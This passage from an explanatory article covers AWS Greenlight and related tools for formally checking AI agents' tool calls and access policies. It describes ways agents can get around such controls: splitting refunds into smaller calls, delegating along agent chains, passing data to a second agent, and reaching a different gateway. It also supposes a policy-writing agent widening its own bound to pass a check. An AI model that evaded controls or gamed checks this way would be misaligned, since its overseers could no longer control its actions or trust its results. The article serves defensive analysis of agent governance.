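Together with the proof about the Cedar rules, this means that every call to the function is for at most $200. Both proofs are needed, because the Cedar proof covers only calls that go through the gateway and the other proof doesn't limit amounts. The argument also needs a closure of the kind described earlier, to show that the agent can't take on the gateway's role or change the function's code or the rules.

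Delegation between agents can weaken the rules in another way. AWS warns that authorization can silently expand as agents pass tasks along a chain, until an agent acts beyond what the original user authorized. Suppose the library clerk's agent can't pay refunds, but it can ask the fees office's agent for help. If the gateway treats the second agent's office as the principal, the library clerk gets the refund. Let U be the requests that the user may make, and A₁ and A₂ those that the two agents may make. A cautious rule allows only requests in:

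U ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂

The library clerk is not allowed to pay refunds, so this set contains no refunds, regardless of the second agent's permissions. To apply the rule, the gateway needs information about the whole chain, not just its last link.

### Rules about the order of calls

An agent can also get around the refund rule by splitting an $800 refund into four of $200, because the rule checks each call separately.

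Greenlight's rules can depend on what has already happened in a task. According to CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a language model drafts rules from a company's data, procedures, security standards and records of the agent's past behavior. Before a rule takes effect, a solver searches every order in which the agent could call its tools for one that breaks the rule. A gateway then enforces the rules at each call. The agent can't see or change the rules, and it can't use unapproved tools or network addresses.

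The service also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, as Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports too. Suppose the course website's agent can read grades and publish pages. The university needs both tools but doesn't want the agent to publish anything after it has read grades. A task of 20 calls to these tools can take 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different orders, and longer tasks have more. A checker doesn't need to try them one by one, because the rule depends on a single fact about the past:

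| State | Read grades | Publish a page |
|---|---|---|
| hasn't read grades | allowed, and the state changes | allowed |
| has read grades | allowed | blocked |

No call leads from the second state back to the first, so an agent that has read grades can never publish in that task. These two states are enough to cover tasks of any length.

A limit on total refunds needs arithmetic. Let t be the total so far and a the next amount, and suppose the gateway allows a refund only if t + a ≤ 500. The total starts at zero. For a violation, a solver would have to find values with:

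t ≤ 500 ∧ t + a ≤ 500 ∧ t + a > 500

The last two parts contradict each other, so no allowed call can take the total above $500. But if the total resets with each task, five tasks can still refund $2,500. The proof is correct for each task, but the university may have wanted a daily limit.

AWS has also released Dogwood, an open-source language for rules of this kind. Its rules can require approval before an action, limit spending, or restrict what an agent does after it sees sensitive information. They use temporal logic, which has terms such as "before" and "always".

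### What Greenlight's proofs assume

Garman, AWS's chief executive, argues for Greenlight with a calculation that Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, quotes. An agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. The exact figure is slightly higher:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that a single one spoils the task. If Greenlight's rules blocked half of the mistakes, the chance that none got through would rise to 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. The other half might include a refund that is within the limit but goes to the wrong student. Blocking a wrong call also doesn't make the agent find the right one, so fewer harmful actions don't necessarily mean more finished tasks.

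Frank Dickson, an analyst whom CBINEWS quotes, praises AWS's documentation for listing what each result depends on:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Tools report correctly what they did. | An identity check returns "verified" for a stranger. |
| The rule or the call specifies who is an administrator. | Greenlight has no other way to know. |
| A value has the spelling that the rule uses. | A rule for one spelling doesn't cover another. |
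| The agent uses the runtime and gateway that the customer named. | The agent can reach a different gateway. |

Some questions also get no definite answer, as with Zelkova. The last row matters most for an agent that holds cloud credentials, because Greenlight's permission check can succeed even when there is another route to the same tool. Greenlight doesn't yet support multi-agent systems, but AWS plans to add this. Until then, one agent could read the grades and pass them to a second agent, which could publish them without having read the grades itself.

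Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst in the same article, asks what happens when an agent tries something for which nobody wrote a rule. Greenlight blocks unapproved tools, but it is harder to deal with an agent that uses an approved tool in a way nobody foresaw. Bellamkonda also points out that a company can turn a refund limit into a precise rule, but not an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers. It is not yet clear how well Greenlight works in real workflows, and AWS has published no terms for moving the rules to another provider.

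Greenlight's documented assumptions suggest that its result covers only calls through a named gateway. The result could be mistaken for an analysis of everything an agent can access, because Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, described Greenlight as a way to examine agents' access controls "and other critical outcomes", according to EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026).

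### Checking what a model writes

Automated Reasoning checks, part of AWS's Bedrock service for language models, are easy to confuse with these tools. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) explains that AWS translates a company's written policies into formal logic and checks a model's output against them. These policies are things like a refund rule in a staff handbook, not access policies.

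An Amazon team uses the checks to review designs for vehicle charging stations. The team translated its technical requirements into logic, and a portal compares each installation proposal with them. AWS says the portal explains each decision and that human experts remain central to the process. These checks cover the proposal's contents and don't evaluate anyone's permissions.

An agent can pass one kind of check and fail the other:

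| The agent writes | The agent calls | Text check | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The limit is $200." | refund $500 | passes | blocks the call |
| "The limit is $500." | refund $150 | finds an error | allows the call |

In the first row, a company that used only the text check would lose $500 even though the agent described the rule correctly. In the second, the gateway alone would not stop the agent from misleading a student. A company whose agent both talks to customers and handles money needs both checks.

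### Microsoft and Google

Dickson notes that checking tool calls outside the agent isn't new. AgentCore's policy feature already did this, as did Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, released in April 2026.

Google's Policy Analyzer can list the resources that an agent's identity can reach, but it doesn't consider the arguments of tool calls.

An agent can also have identities on more than one cloud. Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* describes how a program on AWS can exchange a token for access through Entra, Microsoft's identity service. AWS's Kubernetes service gives programs suitable tokens automatically. Virtual machines have no built-in source of these tokens, so developers have to add an intermediary or use certificates. AWS also accepts SPIFFE certificates and gives their holders temporary credentials for a role, so access can run in the opposite direction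 too.

These exchanges let a company avoid storing long-lived passwords, but they also create chains of access across clouds. Suppose the fees office's agent runs on AWS and can obtain an Entra identity that can read staff email. An analyzer of AWS policies would show only the agent's modest permissions there, while an analyzer of Microsoft's permissions would show that the identity can read email, but not which AWS principals can start the program that uses it. To find the chain, somebody has to add the exchange as a link between the two graphs, as with the code-hosting token earlier.

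### Policies that programs and models write

Agents increasingly write the access policies too. According to SecurityWeek, IAM Policy Autopilot is an open-source tool that analyzes an application's code and helps coding assistants generate identity-based policies for it. AWS presents these policies as a baseline that teams refine as the application changes.

IAM Access Analyzer writes a policy from a role's activity logs, so it can miss calls that the application rarely makes. A policy based on code can include them, because code for restoring data after a disaster, for example, contains the necessary calls even if nobody has run it for years. But it may also allow calls the application shouldn't make. If a coding agent adds an unnecessary call to delete a table, the policy may allow the deletion.

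Language models can write a policy directly from a description, but not reliably. In a 2025 paper, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers found that models without a reasoning step generally wrote policies that were valid in form, but produced one equivalent to the specification only 45.8% of the time. Reasoning models did so 93.7% of the time. Newer models may do better.

A solver can catch many of these errors. The test needed a complete specification for comparison. Few customers have one, but upper and lower bounds are often enough. Let G be the policy the model wrote, B its upper bound and L its lower bound. As in the earlier comparisons, the solver searches for a request that G allows but B does not (G ∧ ¬B), and then for one that L allows but G does not (L ∧ ¬G).

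Suppose the website's agent needs to read and write everything in the folder cs240/site/, and nothing else. The model writes the pattern cs240/site\*, leaving out the last slash. The second search finds nothing, but the first can return cs240/site-backup/grades.csv, which also matches the pattern. There are several ways to remove the unwanted access automatically:

| Repair | Within the upper bound? | Meets the lower bound? |
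|---|---|---|
| delete the statement | yes | no, the agent can't edit the website |
| deny everything outside cs240/site/ | yes | yes |
| send the counterexample to the model and ask for a new version | only if a new check succeeds | only if a new check succeeds |

The deny in the second row works whatever the model wrote, because it turns G into G ∧ B. The deny can't fix a policy that allows too little, so the third method is still useful. With repeated checks, the model's error rate mainly affects how many attempts it needs. If attempts were independent, a model that is right 45.8% of the time would need about 2.2 attempts on average, and one that is right 93.7% of the time would need about 1.1.

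A company can run such comparisons in its deployment pipeline with IAM Access Analyzer's custom policy checks. The agent that writes the policies must not be able to edit the bound B or deploy a policy outside the pipeline. If it could edit B, it could pass the check by widening the bound, even if it only meant to clear an error message.

Someone also has to write the bounds. If a model misreads "the website's files" as "the course's files" and writes both G and B from that reading, both will allow access to Answer.pdf and the solver will find no difference between them. Greenlight has a similar risk because a language model drafts its rules and, as Dickson notes, mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right.
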